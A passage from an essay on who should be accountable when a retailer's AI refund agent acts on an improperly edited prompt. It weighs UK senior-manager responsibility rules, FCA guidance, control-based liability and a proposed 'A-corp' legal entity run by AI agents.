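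Blaming the owner for everything would also give her bad incentives. She could protect herself by having the agent pass every request to a clerk, which would defeat the purpose of having it. Capable managers might decline to own agents. The people who could have banned the shared password would have less reason to act, since the owner would be punished instead.

British financial regulation has a partial answer. Each senior manager is responsible for a defined area, but the regulator can penalize a manager for the firm's breach of a rule there only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. By that standard, the finance director wouldn't be at fault for the 300-day edit itself, but she might be if an auditor had told her about the shared password and she had done nothing.

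How this applies to agents is still unsettled. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, on an FCA report about AI in retail finance, A&O Shearman expected the regime to stay unchanged but predicted some clarification for autonomous systems. A week before the November guidance, David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's published findings on good practice did little to clarify what it expects. The guidance confirms that senior managers remain responsible. According to Albu's summary, the guidance doesn't specify how many transcripts a reasonable manager reads, or whether she has to understand the prompt herself.

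A standard of reasonable steps also leaves nobody to blame for some harm. The model may miscount in one case out of a thousand even after everyone has tested it sensibly. The customer can still claim the refund that the policy promised her, and the retailer should absorb the cost, as it does with parcels that break in transit. If managers insist on finding a culprit for every loss, employees will write less down, and the retailer will lose the records it needs for the next case.

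In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to connect every action by an AI to "the humans most able to control" it, a standard based on control rather than formal ownership. An inquiry into the 300-day edit would then start with whoever ran the password system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt this will be enough, because agents make countless decisions that no person reviews, and people may be unable to tell which agent acted in a swarm drawn from different companies. If the retailer's agent negotiates with a courier's agent, which relies on a third firm's address service, finding the person responsible could take more time than the refund justifies.

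One proposal is a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, so anyone could trace an action to the entity and its owners. The AI agents managing it would have a reason to avoid owing damages, because they would need its money for their goals. Owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

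The tracing would be useful now, and a company could adopt it without creating a new entity by giving each agent its own credentials. The separate entity is harder to justify for a refund agent. Rivers took Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected that defense. An A-corp would make something like it available by law. If the entity had no money, a customer with a valid claim would have to prove that its owners could have prevented the harm. The retailer is a better party to sue because it chose the agent, profits from it and can switch it off.

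The retailer can require the owner of the instructions to explain and correct a mistake even if she wasn't at fault, but it should base blame on what she knew and could have changed. This works only if the owner, here the finance director, can see the text in force, demand tests, block a release and suspend the refund tool without asking engineering. If the retailer won't give her those powers, it should name as owner the person who already has them, even if that is a platform engineer who never wanted to decide how long customers have to return a product.
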